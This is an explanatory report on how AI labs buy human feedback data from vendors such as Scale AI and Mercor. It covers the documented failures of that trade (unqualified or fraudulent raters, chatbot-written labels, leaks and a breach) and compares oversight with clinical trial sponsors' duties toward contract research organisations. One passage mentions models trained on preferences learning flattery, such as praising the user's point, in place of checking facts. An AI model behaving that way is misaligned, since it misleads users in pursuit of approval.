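# Quality assurance and accountability for human feedback data bought from outside suppliers

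## How labs buy human feedback and drug companies buy trials

Human feedback data are judgements, scores, rubrics and written answers that people produce to train or evaluate an AI model. Chatbot developers, or labs, use them late in training, after a model has learned from an enormous body of writing how to continue text. People's judgements then teach it which continuations make good answers. Labs buy much of this data from outside companies, or vendors, which recruit and manage the raters who produce it. Vendors call raters annotators, experts, labellers or AI trainers.

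A lab that buys human feedback from an outside supplier receives judgements from people it has never met, working under managers it does not employ. Someone has to check that the data is what the supplier says it is. Drug companies have had a similar problem for decades, because they pay contractors to test medicines in hospitals they do not own.

### The path of one judgement

The most familiar product is preference data, in which a person says which of two or more model answers is better. Once the lab and the vendor have a contract, they start by agreeing on instructions. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, describes these as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Outsiders seldom see them, but OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. The file later disappeared from the web, and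 Lambert hosts a recovered copy.

The vendor finds raters and gives them access to the lab's model. The answers they compare usually come from that model or a close relative, because preference data work best on the kind of text the model already writes. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then marks a point on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points, which leaves no room for a tie. Other workers review the result, and the vendor sends it off in a lot, meaning one delivery that the lab accepts or rejects as a unit. An invented record gives the idea:

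| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Write a short notice telling tenants that the lift will be out of service next week. |
| Answer A | The lift will be out of service next week while engineers replace the cable. We are sorry for the trouble. If you cannot manage the stairs, please call the office. |
| Answer B | The lift is out of service next week. Use the stairs. |
| Choice | 2 out of 5 (A somewhat better) |
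| Reason | More polite, and it helps people who need the lift. |
| Rater | R-2081 |
| Time spent | 2 min 10 s |
| Vendor's review | Accepted |
| Lot | Week 3 of 6 |

Labs commonly boil the choice down to a bare verdict, "A beat B", before training on it. The rater's hesitation disappears at that point.

Many labs then train a reward model, a separate model that learns from preference data to predict which answers people favour. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

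$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Training shifts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices more probable, and surprising choices shift them further. Suppose the reward model already scores A two points above B, which gives A an 88% chance of winning. A record in which B wins then shifts the scores about seven times as much as one in which A wins, whether a careful rater noticed something or a tired one hit the wrong button. The lab then trains its main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

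Direct preference optimisation uses no reward model. The lab trains the main model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With either method, a single record slightly adjusts a very large number of parameters, so it is hard to identify a bad record from the finished model.

### Why there is usually no answer key

A may not have been the better notice. It is kinder, but the model made up the cable, which the prompt never mentioned, so a rater who puts truthfulness first would have picked B. The instructions might settle which notice to prefer, or they might not cover this case.

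In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls preferences "what we reach for when there is no right answer". The chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so a model can learn from the comparison even when both are wrong. People's preferences drift while they label and change with how a question is framed. On complicated matters, people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or an instruction to write only in lower case, a lab can build comparison pairs automatically.

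So a lab cannot check the ratings in a lot against an answer key. When two raters disagree about the lift notice, one may have been careless, or both may have read closely and weighed tact against accuracy differently. R-2081's record could look exactly the same even if the rater had tossed a coin and asked a chatbot to write the reason.

A lab can observe one outcome, whether its model improves. Lambert reports that buyers hope for a visible gain by the fourth or fifth week of deliveries. This is a coarse test, because a model can improve on average even if some of the data is junk, and benchmark scores don't show whether the physicians the lab paid for were physicians. Outsiders also cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its raters received, and Lambert describes the link from data to behaviour as largely unaudited.

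### From comparisons to rubrics

Simple comparisons turned out to be a crude signal. Dzieza and Field (2025) explain in *Feeding the machine*, an article for The Verge, that models trained on them learn superficial tricks, such as praising the user's point, more readily than they learn to check facts. Training went better for programming because code either runs or fails. No such test exists for a legal brief, so labs began paying professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or another model uses to score an answer. In a medical benchmark that OpenAI released, the rubric for a question about an unresponsive neighbour gives credit for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and includes 16 further criteria. A single rubric can take ten hours or more to refine. People in the industry told Dzieza and Field that labs order tens to hundreds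 of thousands of rubrics for one training run.

The work has accordingly split into different tasks. For *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers. Some write rubrics, some grade other people's rubrics, and some apply rubrics to chatbot answers. Others write ideal answers or look for "stumpers", requests that make the model fail. Vendors also sell simulated software in which a model practises office tasks and is scored. Labs still buy plain comparisons as well.

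The change makes quality easier to check, because a second expert can read and dispute a written criterion but not a click. It also makes errors more damaging, because a wrong criterion misgrades every answer that a lab scores with it, whereas a wrong click spoils only one pair.

### The vendors

The trade divides loosely into managed services, expert marketplaces and crowd platforms, though most large vendors do some of each. A managed service such as Invisible Technologies breaks a task down, finds and trains the raters, checks their work and delivers the finished data. An expert marketplace such as Mercor recruits people with credentials and supplies them to labs, usually by the hour and at a mark-up. A crowd platform opens its tasks to a large and changing pool of people, as Amazon Mechanical Turk did for image labels. Crowd platforms also face demand for credentials. PYMNTS's *AI Labs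 Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform.

Vendors also buy from one another. In early 2024 Scale AI, then the best-known supplier, asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. A lab that contracts with Scale in such an arrangement has its code judged by people who came through a company it may never have dealt with.

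| Vendor | Main business | Latest revenue figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Expert marketplace | $614 million, first half of 2026 |
| Surge AI | Projects staffed through its subsidiary DataAnnotation | $1.2 billion, 2024 |
| Handshake | Expert marketplace built on a student job site | $1 billion a year, annualised, 2026 |
| Scale AI | Crowd platforms and model evaluations | $870 million, 2024 |
| micro1 | Expert marketplace | $500 million a year, annualised, August 2026 |
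| Invisible Technologies | Managed service | $134 million, 2024 |

Most of these figures come from company profiles by Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, and they are hard to compare with one another. An annualised figure scales a short recent period up to a year, which makes a fast-growing company look larger than its total for the past year would. The Mercor figure comes from a financial document that The Information reported on and the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026) summarised.

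Nobody has a reliable estimate of the whole market's size. Investors and insiders gave Dzieza and Field a rough estimate of more than $10 billion for 2025. Contrary Research quotes a market report that values data labelling at $2.6 billion in 2026, which looks wrong because it is hard to reconcile with the revenues in the table. Contrary's own range of $35 billion to $70 billion looks like salesmanship, since one input comes from the head of a company that sells the data.

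Headcounts need the same care. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, and put its network at more than five million experts. Dzieza had reported in March that around 30,000 professionals worked on the platform each week. The weekly figure is a better guide to who is likely to have judged a given lot.

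A handful of labs do most of the buying. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. These customers can leave, and losing one hurts a supplier. After Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, several of Meta's rivals took their business elsewhere, though some later returned. A large lab therefore has the bargaining power to demand records and checks if it wants them, but a small buyer mostly doesn't. Lambert describes vendors that are short of raters and serve customers with big budgets and famous names first.

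### Contracts, pay and secrecy

In Lambert's example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a batch of data arriving every week. The first weeks are for calibration, and the lab expects to discard a larger share of those early batches. Labs must book popular subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Default terms often forbid the buyer from publishing what it makes from the data.

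The schedule puts pressure on the buyer as well as the raters. The answers being rated come from the lab's current model, so they become less useful as the lab moves on to the next one. But a lab that pauses to investigate a questionable batch may lose its slot with the vendor. Lambert mentions inexperienced teams that had to keep collecting comparisons from models they no longer trusted. Some waste is normal, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reach a final model.

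Raters usually work as independent contractors. Contrary Research's profile of Mercor puts average pay at $85 an hour in October 2025, and Zhidongxi reports that about two thirds of the company's revenue goes to its contractors. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, lists advertised rates in October 2026 of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a condensed-matter physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer. At the low end, Dzieza describes a Mercor project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour, until the company closed it and offered them the same job at $16.

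Many raters do not know whom they are working for. Managers refer to "the client" and give the project a code name. A rater who works out the customer's identity is not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues. DataAnnotation's website does not mention its parent company, Surge. Labs have a commercial reason for this secrecy, since an order for rubrics reveals what a model cannot yet do. But the secrecy also means that a rater who notices that the instructions make no sense, or that a colleague is pasting in chatbot text, can tell only the vendor, which is under pressure to deliver a lot of work by the end of the week.

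### How a drug company buys a trial

Suppose a company wants to test a new drug for high blood pressure. It is the trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for starting, managing and financing the trial. Its staff write a protocol, which sets out who may take part, what doctors will measure and how statisticians will analyse the results. The sponsor often hires another company, called a contract research organisation (CRO), to find hospitals and clinics for the trial and to check on them. Each hospital or clinic is a trial site, where an investigator, usually a doctor, leads the work.

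An ethics committee independent of the sponsor must approve the plan before anyone enrols. Participants then give consent. At a visit, a nurse records the participant's blood pressure in their chart, and someone at the site copies the reading into the trial's database. The CRO's staff check entries, and the sponsor analyses the full dataset and sends the results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug, and its inspectors can visit the site and ask to see the chart. Good Clinical Practice (GCP), the international standard for running trials, currently ICH E6(R3), sets out each party's duties to the others. The sponsor remains responsible even if it hires a CRO.

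A drug trial sponsor is in a similar position to a lab buying feedback data. Both depend on a number recorded by someone they don't know and supplied by a contractor who is paid to deliver it. Neither can repeat the original observation. The sponsor did not see the nurse take the reading and cannot measure the patient again as they were that morning. The lab cannot repeat R-2081's first look at the lift notices, though it can get another rater's opinion.

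The roles match only in part. The lab corresponds to the sponsor, and the vendor does the work of the CRO and often of the site too. The rater most resembles the nurse, but is also something like the blood pressure cuff, because the rater's judgement is itself the measurement and there is no separate instrument to recalibrate. An investigator knows who the sponsor is because the protocol includes the sponsor's name. An ordinary purchase of preference data involves no ethics committee and no regulator that reviews the results before the product goes on sale.

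More is also at stake in each trial record, because a badly run trial can kill a participant. That risk justifies paying people to compare database entries with patients' charts, an expense that would not be justified for one opinion about a lift notice. A clinical control is worth borrowing if it helps the buyer see how the data was produced, at a cost in proportion to what is at stake.

### Quality control, quality assurance and accountability

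People in the data trade use these terms more or less interchangeably. GCP distinguishes the first two, and R-2081's coin toss shows why the distinction is useful.

Quality control means checking the work itself against its requirements. For example, a reviewer can judge the lift notices again without seeing the first verdict, or a vendor can mix in a gold question, which is a task with an answer agreed in advance. Such checks might catch R-2081.

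Quality assurance covers the planned arrangements that give someone good reason to trust the whole process, including the checks. It includes finding out how R-2081 got through recruitment, whether reviewers have time to read what they approve, and whether anyone has tested the gold questions on a person who guesses. A vendor can inspect thousands of records a day and still have poor quality assurance if its reviewers approve records without reading them.

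Accountability means that an identifiable party must answer for the data by explaining what happened, showing evidence to someone entitled to ask for it, and facing consequences if the explanation fails. In the coin-toss case, accountability determines whether the vendor tells the lab, who pays for replacement data, and who finds out which models the lab has already trained on the lot. If a vendor runs excellent checks but keeps the results to itself, the lab has to take the quality control on trust. A contract's promise of a full refund for bad data is worth little if neither side inspects the lots.

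## What vendors claim about their data and where the claims have failed

A lab that orders expert human feedback has to believe several things at once. Suppose a vendor sells the lot that contains R-2081's verdict on the lift notices as the work of experienced property managers. The lab is then relying on five claims:

1. R-2081 is who the vendor says, with the career on the CV.
2. R-2081 chose between the notices, rather than asking a chatbot to choose.
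3. R-2081 read both notices and followed the instructions with care.
4. Neither the vendor nor R-2081 passed the work to anyone the lab doesn't know about.
5. The vendor keeps the data confidential and has no interest that conflicts with the lab's.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. For example, a vendor may supply a real property manager who picks answers at random, or an impostor who works carefully. Most of the public evidence concerns two vendors, Scale AI and Mercor, and comes from leaked documents, former workers and lawsuits. The documents deserve the most weight because the companies wrote them for their own use, whereas former workers may have grudges and plaintiffs want to win.

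### The rater is who the vendor says

Scale ran a programme called Bulba Experts to train Google's AI systems, and was supposed to staff it with experts in the relevant fields. In 2025 Inc. magazine reported on internal documents about the programme from March 2023 to April 2024, and Landymore summarised the findings for the news site Futurism in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into Is Reportedly a Clown Show*. According to the documents, workers had swamped the programme with spam, a term that covered gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Memos and guidelines called for managers to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Screening by nationality is a poor substitute for checking degrees, because it excludes qualified people such as a Kenyan physicist. Former contractors also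 told Inc. that some banned workers came back through a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

Inc. relied on people's recollections for its account of the missing credentials. A former manager who approved contributors' work at Remotasks, one of Scale's platforms, told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. The same person recalled Scale's allocation team adding 800 spammers to the manager's group at once. A former contributor said many colleagues lacked the advanced degrees the work often required.

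Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, called the story full of inaccuracies. In a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), he said Scale had safeguards to detect and remove spam before delivery. Scale may have had them, and they would answer the charge about gibberish, but not the one about degrees, because a spam filter wouldn't normally stop a fluent, plausible answer from someone who never studied the subject. Inc. left open whether Google had received work by people without the required credentials.

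In Mercor's best-known case, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told a staff meeting in early 2026 that an employee had embezzled company funds and no longer worked there. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) identified the employee as the lead manager on the Anthropic account. Several former employees told Forbes that he had enrolled his father and brother as expert raters and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in supposed bonuses. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that the company had recovered the money and that customers had lost nothing. The manager and Anthropic declined to comment.

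A former employee gave a slightly more favorable account in Gazetteer's *New troubles at Mercor*, saying that the project needed PhD-level computer science and that the manager's father, the only such expert the manager knew, did most of the work. By this account, Mercor's payroll system couldn't pay contractors daily, so the manager often paid them through Venmo, a payment app, and logged the transfers as "special bonuses". If this account is right, the father may have been qualified, but he was hardly an independent recruit, since his son ran the project. Hagberg's reply addresses the payments but not who judged the answers.

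Two of Forbes's sources said the manager's scheme came to light through Mercor's accounts rather than the data, because Mercor had paid contractors more than it billed Anthropic on several projects. They also said that Anthropic was unaware of the incident.

Forbes also reported, citing several sources, that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials to pass identity checks and work for the company. The suspicion is unconfirmed. If it is correct, the operatives used real credentials that belonged to other people, and a vendor that checks only whether a degree exists would miss the problem.

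Complaints about unqualified raters predate both stories. Edwin Chen founded Surge after working at Google, Twitter and Facebook, where he was dismayed by mislabelled data from workers without relevant backgrounds. *Feeding the machine* reports that he dismissed the vendors as "body shops". Chen now competes with those vendors, but he formed this opinion as a customer.

### A person made the judgement

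The Bulba documents include some direct evidence on this claim. Workers submitted so much machine-written text that Scale advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's prose. The amount is unknown, but researchers have measured how often workers do this on the crowdsourcing platforms that academics use.

In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to shorten abstracts of medical papers. They recorded keystrokes to detect pasted text and trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study is mainly of historical interest because the sample was very small and the models of that year were far weaker than today's.

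In a larger follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues found that around 30% of workers used a language model when the instructions didn't mention models. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut the rate by about half. The model-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked Prolific participants directly, and 34% admitted to using a model to answer open-ended survey questions.

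These figures are surprisingly close given how different the methods are, but the machine-made share of a vendor's lot could be higher or lower than a third. Vendors can watch their raters more closely than a university can, and a physicist earning $170 an hour has more to lose than someone paid a little to summarise abstracts. On the other hand, current models can do much more of an expert's work than the models in these studies could, which makes using them more tempting.

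All three studies also measured writing, whereas a preference is a click, which gives a classifier no text to examine. Passing an ordinary attention check doesn't prove that a person made the choice, either. The political scientist Westwood (2025) built an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of the attention checks he gave it.

If R-2081 let a chatbot choose between the notices, the lab paid human rates for a judgment it could have gotten from a model for almost nothing. Worse, the lab may count that judgment as independent human confirmation of the choices its models already make.

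### The rater followed the instructions with care

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe a system that relies on an honour code or cumbersome expert checks. Engineers usually treat the resulting labels as the gold standard in training. One member of the team works at Meta, a large buyer of such data, so the description is partly an insider's.

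A number between 0 and 1, θ, represents a rater's commitment. In the simplest version, θ is the share of tasks on which the rater makes a judgement, and the rater tosses a coin on the rest. The rater chooses θ and the buyer cannot see it, a situation economists call moral hazard. Disagreement between raters does not reveal θ, for the reason the lift notices illustrate. The finished model does not reveal it either, because labs mix data from many people and from other models before training.

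In 2025, Business Insider found Google Docs files in which Scale, a vendor, had tried to sort its own workforce. Anyone with the link could open them. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document Practices* (Ticong, 2025) describes spreadsheets that paired workers' personal email addresses with verdicts such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks", and others recorded contractors whom Scale had "mistakenly banned".

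So the company believed that some of its raters were cheating, and it sometimes accused the wrong people. Wrongful bans matter to a buyer as well as cheating, because they can replace careful raters with unknown ones. The lists do not show how many of the accused cheated, and they include no rate to compare with another vendor's.

### The work stayed with known parties

Subcontracting is common and can be harmless. Scale turned to Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, presumably because it couldn't find them fast enough itself. But a vendor's claim about its recruitment fails if the lab doesn't know about the subcontracting, because the lab may have approved one company's recruitment and received workers recruited by another.

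Work can also change hands further down the chain. The former employee in Gazetteer alleges that most of an expert project went to the manager's father. A borrowed or stolen account has the same effect, because the person on the vendor's list is not the person doing the work. Banned workers who return under new accounts make one rater look like several, so their repeated opinion can pass for agreement.

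The materials may also have undisclosed owners. Plaintiffs in a class action in Northern California allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. They also accuse it of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the results with clients. BHRRC's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* reports that Mercor strongly disputes the claims and calls them speculative. Even if every rater is genuine, an accountant writing a realistic task may be tempted to start from a former employer's spreadsheet, and the lab would then be training on a document that the vendor had no right to sell.

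There is little public evidence on this fourth claim. Nobody outside the contracting parties knows how often work moves between companies or households, and the known cases became public by accident.

### The data is confidential and the vendor is loyal

Customers have reacted most visibly to concerns about secrecy and ownership. Several labs suspended or ended contracts over them, but no lab has publicly dropped Scale or Mercor over raters' qualifications.

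The exposed Google Docs also contained confidential client information. Business Insider reviewed 85 documents totaling thousands of pages. At least seven were confidential manuals for Google that described weaknesses of its chatbot Bard and how workers should address them. Meta's files covered speech training, and xAI's included 700 prompts for making a chatbot better at conversation. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from its systems.

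Anyone with the link could edit some of the files, so the leak was also a quality problem. A stranger could in principle have altered the instructions raters saw. Nobody has reported that this happened, but a lab whose labels looked odd would have had to rule it out.

Mercor was breached in March 2026 through its use of LiteLLM, a third-party open-source library that connects software to AI models. Attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library, which were available for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed the breach, which may have exposed company and user data.

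The hacking group Lapsus$, which had reason to exaggerate, claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, including candidates' profiles, video interviews and source code. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, gives the alleged asking price as $1 million for non-exclusive use, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day. He notes that outsiders don't know how much of the stolen material was training data.

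The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) described investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic and a class action covering more than 40,000 people. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects during its investigation. Meta had still not returned in July, but other customers evidently kept buying, as Zhidongxi relayed that month that Mercor's annualised revenue had reached $2 billion in June.

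Even a vendor that keeps client data secure can lose customers if one of their competitors buys a stake in it. Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. According to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a competitor to Scale AI, raises funds at $500M valuation*, OpenAI and Google then planned to cut ties with Scale, presumably because their research plans might reach Meta. Scale denies sharing confidential information with Meta.

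There is no public evidence that Scale shared its customers' information with Meta. OpenAI had already been reducing its work with Scale for months before Meta's investment, so the deal doesn't explain every departure. But a lab could hardly have verified Scale's denial from outside, and a rival that saw the lab's orders for rubrics would have learned what its next model was supposed to do. Leaving was an easy precaution because other vendors were eager for the work.

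Foreign ownership raises a similar concern. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation and warns that foreign investors in American vendors might gain access to valuable data. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, raises the question of a more ordinary conflict of interest in Mercor's purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that Foody had personally backed. This concerns Mercor's shareholders more than its customers.

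The latest dispute is about vendors' other customers. Forbes reported in 2026 that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The figure is second-hand, from two entrepreneurs who attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter ChinaTalk named nine vendors in connection with such work, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and Invisible. The evidence varied from company to company, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, which summarises both investigations.

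ChinaTalk cited data indicating that Mercor had sold Alibaba simulated software for training models to program. Forbes had seen communications that suggested purchase arrangements with an Alibaba employee, but it did not identify the goods. In September, Mercor published a guide describing how its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train Qwen3.5, an Alibaba model. The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of tasks rose from 16% to 27%. The guide does not mention a purchase by Alibaba.

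By early December, the founders of micro1 and Scale were publicly criticising Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, and the accusation grew into a claim that Mercor was selling OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to China. *AI-market billionaires fall out over Mercor*, a Russian article by Kulikova on RB.RU, relays Foody's response from Forbes. He confirmed that Mercor has Chinese clients, said they accounted for under 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

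Everyone in this argument has a commercial interest. Micro1 and Scale compete with Mercor. Mercor wants more of the business in question and plans to open an office in Asia next year, as Osawa reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Mercor is not the only vendor in this business. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* is about Appen, an older vendor.

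Any judgment of the dispute depends on what Mercor sold. If its experts wrote new programming tasks for a Chinese client, an American lab has lost some of its lead but nothing it owned. If Mercor resold tasks that a lab had commissioned and paid to keep exclusive, that would be a breach of trust. Mercor may instead have sold a standard dataset that it built at its own expense and offers to everyone. Forbes described products of that sort, and ChinaTalk said vendors may adapt or reuse their simulated software. The 1% figure doesn't show which of these Mercor sold, because a copy of an expensive dataset can be cheap.

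### How much bad labels matter

A lab might reasonably tolerate some of these failures. If training averages over hundreds of thousands of judgements, perhaps a few thousand random ones have little effect. Experiments partly support this view.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added errors to preference data for summaries and dialogue. They found that raising the error rate by ten percentage points could lower the win rate of a model trained on this data by 30 percentage points. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model's answer beats a rival's.

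*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv et al., 2025) reports a much more reassuring result. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, on mathematics and reversed 40% of the verdicts on its answers. Its accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when all the verdicts were correct. The task probably explains part of the difference from Gao's result. A model practising mathematics makes many attempts and may already have much of the ability it needs, so a weak signal can be enough to bring that ability out. A fixed set of human preferences offers fewer chances for errors to cancel.

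A lab that accepts a batch of data because its model's score went up could be paying for noise, as another experiment from 2025 suggests. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues rewarded a mathematical version of Qwen at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random rewards. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) then found signs that Qwen had seen the test questions in its original training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards helped reliably.

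The kind of error matters at least as much as the number of errors. In Liu and colleagues' simplest model, if careful raters would prefer answer A with probability $p$, the recorded labels favour A with probability

$$\theta p + \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

The table gives the share of labels that favour A in two hypothetical lots. In the first, one label in five is a coin toss, so θ is 0.8. In the second, one label in five comes from a shared habit of always picking B, perhaps because several raters consult the same chatbot.

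| Source of the labels | A is clearly better | A is slightly better |
|---|---|---|
| Careful raters only | 88% | 55% |
| One in five is a coin toss | 80% | 54% |
| One in five always picks B | 70% | 44% |

Coin tosses pull the figures towards 50% but never past it, so with enough records a reward model still learns that A is better. For close calls, though, the lab needs about 56% more records to learn as much as it would from careful raters, so $500,000 spent on such a batch buys roughly what $320,000 of careful work would.

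A habit shared among raters is worse because it reverses close calls, and buying more of the same data only raises the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer. This is the main reason to care whether raters consulted a chatbot, even a good one. Deliberate corruption is the same kind of problem, because the rater chooses errors that push the model in one direction.

Expert data may be more vulnerable to unqualified raters than it appears from the averages. A lab might collect thousands of opinions on tone but only a handful on a rare drug interaction, and one unqualified rater could supply most of that handful.

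### What stays hidden after delivery

Almost none of this evidence comes from batches that a lab accepted. Inc.'s documents and witnesses describe what workers submitted to Scale, and Scale says it cleaned the work before delivery. Settling the disagreement would require tracing a sample of labels from a delivered batch to the people who made them and asking other experts to judge the same answers. Nobody has published such an examination of the Bulba work or of the Anthropic project at Mercor.

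Customers are in the best position to know whether a vendor's claims about its data are true, but they have reasons to keep quiet. A lab that admits to buying bad data invites questions about its models and tells competitors what it was buying. Google and xAI declined to comment on the exposed Scale files, and Meta did not respond. Some customers may also be unaware of problems with their data. Forbes's sources say Anthropic did not know about the fraud on its own account.

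The total number of raters is also missing, so readers can't tell how serious the spam problem was. Eight hundred spammers would be a disaster among a thousand raters but a minor problem among a hundred thousand. The public record doesn't support a ranking of vendors either. Scale and Mercor are large and famous, and they have many former employees who talk to reporters. A smaller vendor with no reported scandals may have excellent raters, or reporters may never have looked into it.

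## Who is responsible when the work is contracted out

Anthropic reportedly did not know about the fraud on its Mercor account. In a drug trial, that would be a poor excuse, because a sponsor is responsible for the work it contracts out as well as for its own. No such rule exists for feedback data, so a lab and its vendors can divide responsibility however they like or leave it unassigned.

### The clinical rule

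Section 3.6 of the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of the international standard, sets out the rule. In the blood pressure trial, for example, the sponsor hires a CRO to find and visit hospitals.

The sponsor and the CRO put their agreement in writing before the work starts (3.6.1) and update it if the division of work changes significantly (3.6.2). The agreement lists each activity the CRO takes on, and the sponsor keeps every activity that isn't listed (3.6.4). For example, if the agreement doesn't say who makes sure the blood pressure monitors are accurate, that job is the sponsor's, even if the sponsor assumed the CRO would do it. If a trial has several sponsors and their agreement leaves a responsibility unassigned, all of them have it (3.6.11).

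Clause 3.6.6 covers the work on the list. A sponsor may transfer any or all of its activities, but it keeps "ultimate responsibility" for them, including for the reliability of the data. So if the CRO's staff write up hospital visits they never made, the sponsor still has to explain why it relied on them. Under the same clause, the CRO should manage the quality of its own work and tell the sponsor about incidents that might affect participants' safety or the trial's results. A similar clause in a data contract would cover a case like Mercor's, at least if Gazetteer's source is right that the manager's father did most of the work.

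A sponsor can't answer for work it can't examine, so other clauses give it ways to check the CRO's work. The sponsor assesses the CRO's suitability (3.6.7), has access to the CRO's procedures and performance figures (3.6.8), and oversees important work that the CRO subcontracts (3.6.9). Under 3.6.3, the hospitals and the CRO agree to let the sponsor monitor and audit them and to let regulators inspect them, with direct access to their premises and source records. Source records are the first records of what someone observed, such as the patient's chart.

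The standard lets a CRO rely on a quality system it built for another purpose if the system suits the trial (3.6.10). The sponsor matches its oversight to the risks (3.9.5), so it doesn't have to send an auditor to every clinic that does a routine task such as weighing patients.

### The American rule

Under the US federal regulation 21 CFR 312.52, a clinical trial sponsor can transfer its obligations to a contract research organization, but only in writing. The sponsor keeps any obligation the document doesn't describe, though one general sentence is enough to transfer all of them.

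Under the regulation, a CRO that takes on an obligation must comply with the rules attached to it and faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor if it fails. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore take action directly against the CRO over the invented hospital visits. The ICH text also gives the CRO duties, but it has no equivalent enforcement provision, so any penalty for a CRO has to come from national law or from its contract.

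There is a good case for either rule. Under the ICH rule, the party that chose the contractor and set its budget always answers for the whole trial, so a sponsor can't pay a thinly funded company to take the blame. The American rule lets the regulator act against whoever did the damage. A CRO may work for twenty sponsors, and action by the regulator protects all of them, whereas a single dissatisfied sponsor may just quietly hire another CRO.

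Hennig, Hundt and colleagues (2017), in *Current practice and perspectives in CRO oversight*, quote 2013 FDA guidance under which clinical trial sponsors can transfer monitoring to a contract research organization (CRO) but remain responsible for overseeing it. They also report that the FDA had begun sending more inspection findings and warning letters directly to sponsors, whereas most had previously gone to investigators and CROs.

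A lab can copy most of the ICH rule into a contract, but not the American rule's threat of regulatory action, because no regulator licenses or inspects data vendors the way the FDA inspects CROs. Only a vendor's customers or the ordinary courts can penalize it.

### How sponsors supervise their contractors

Hennig and colleagues surveyed German drug companies in 2015, and 18 of the 25 they approached took part. Some companies returned more than one questionnaire, so the percentages below are based on 22 questionnaires. Not everyone answered every question.

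| Practice | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Chart of who does, answers for and must hear about each task | 95% |
| Plan for escalating problems | 90% |
| Standard oversight tools, such as performance measures | 84% |
| Audit of the CRO before the study starts | 69% |
| Mandatory audit of the CRO during the study | 21% |

The chart at the top is nearly universal, probably because it requires few resources. Routine audits during a study are much rarer. All respondents held audits at least sometimes, but most waited for a reason, usually a quality problem. Waiting is sensible if the performance measures are good, but a CRO that falsifies its figures convincingly will not trigger an audit.

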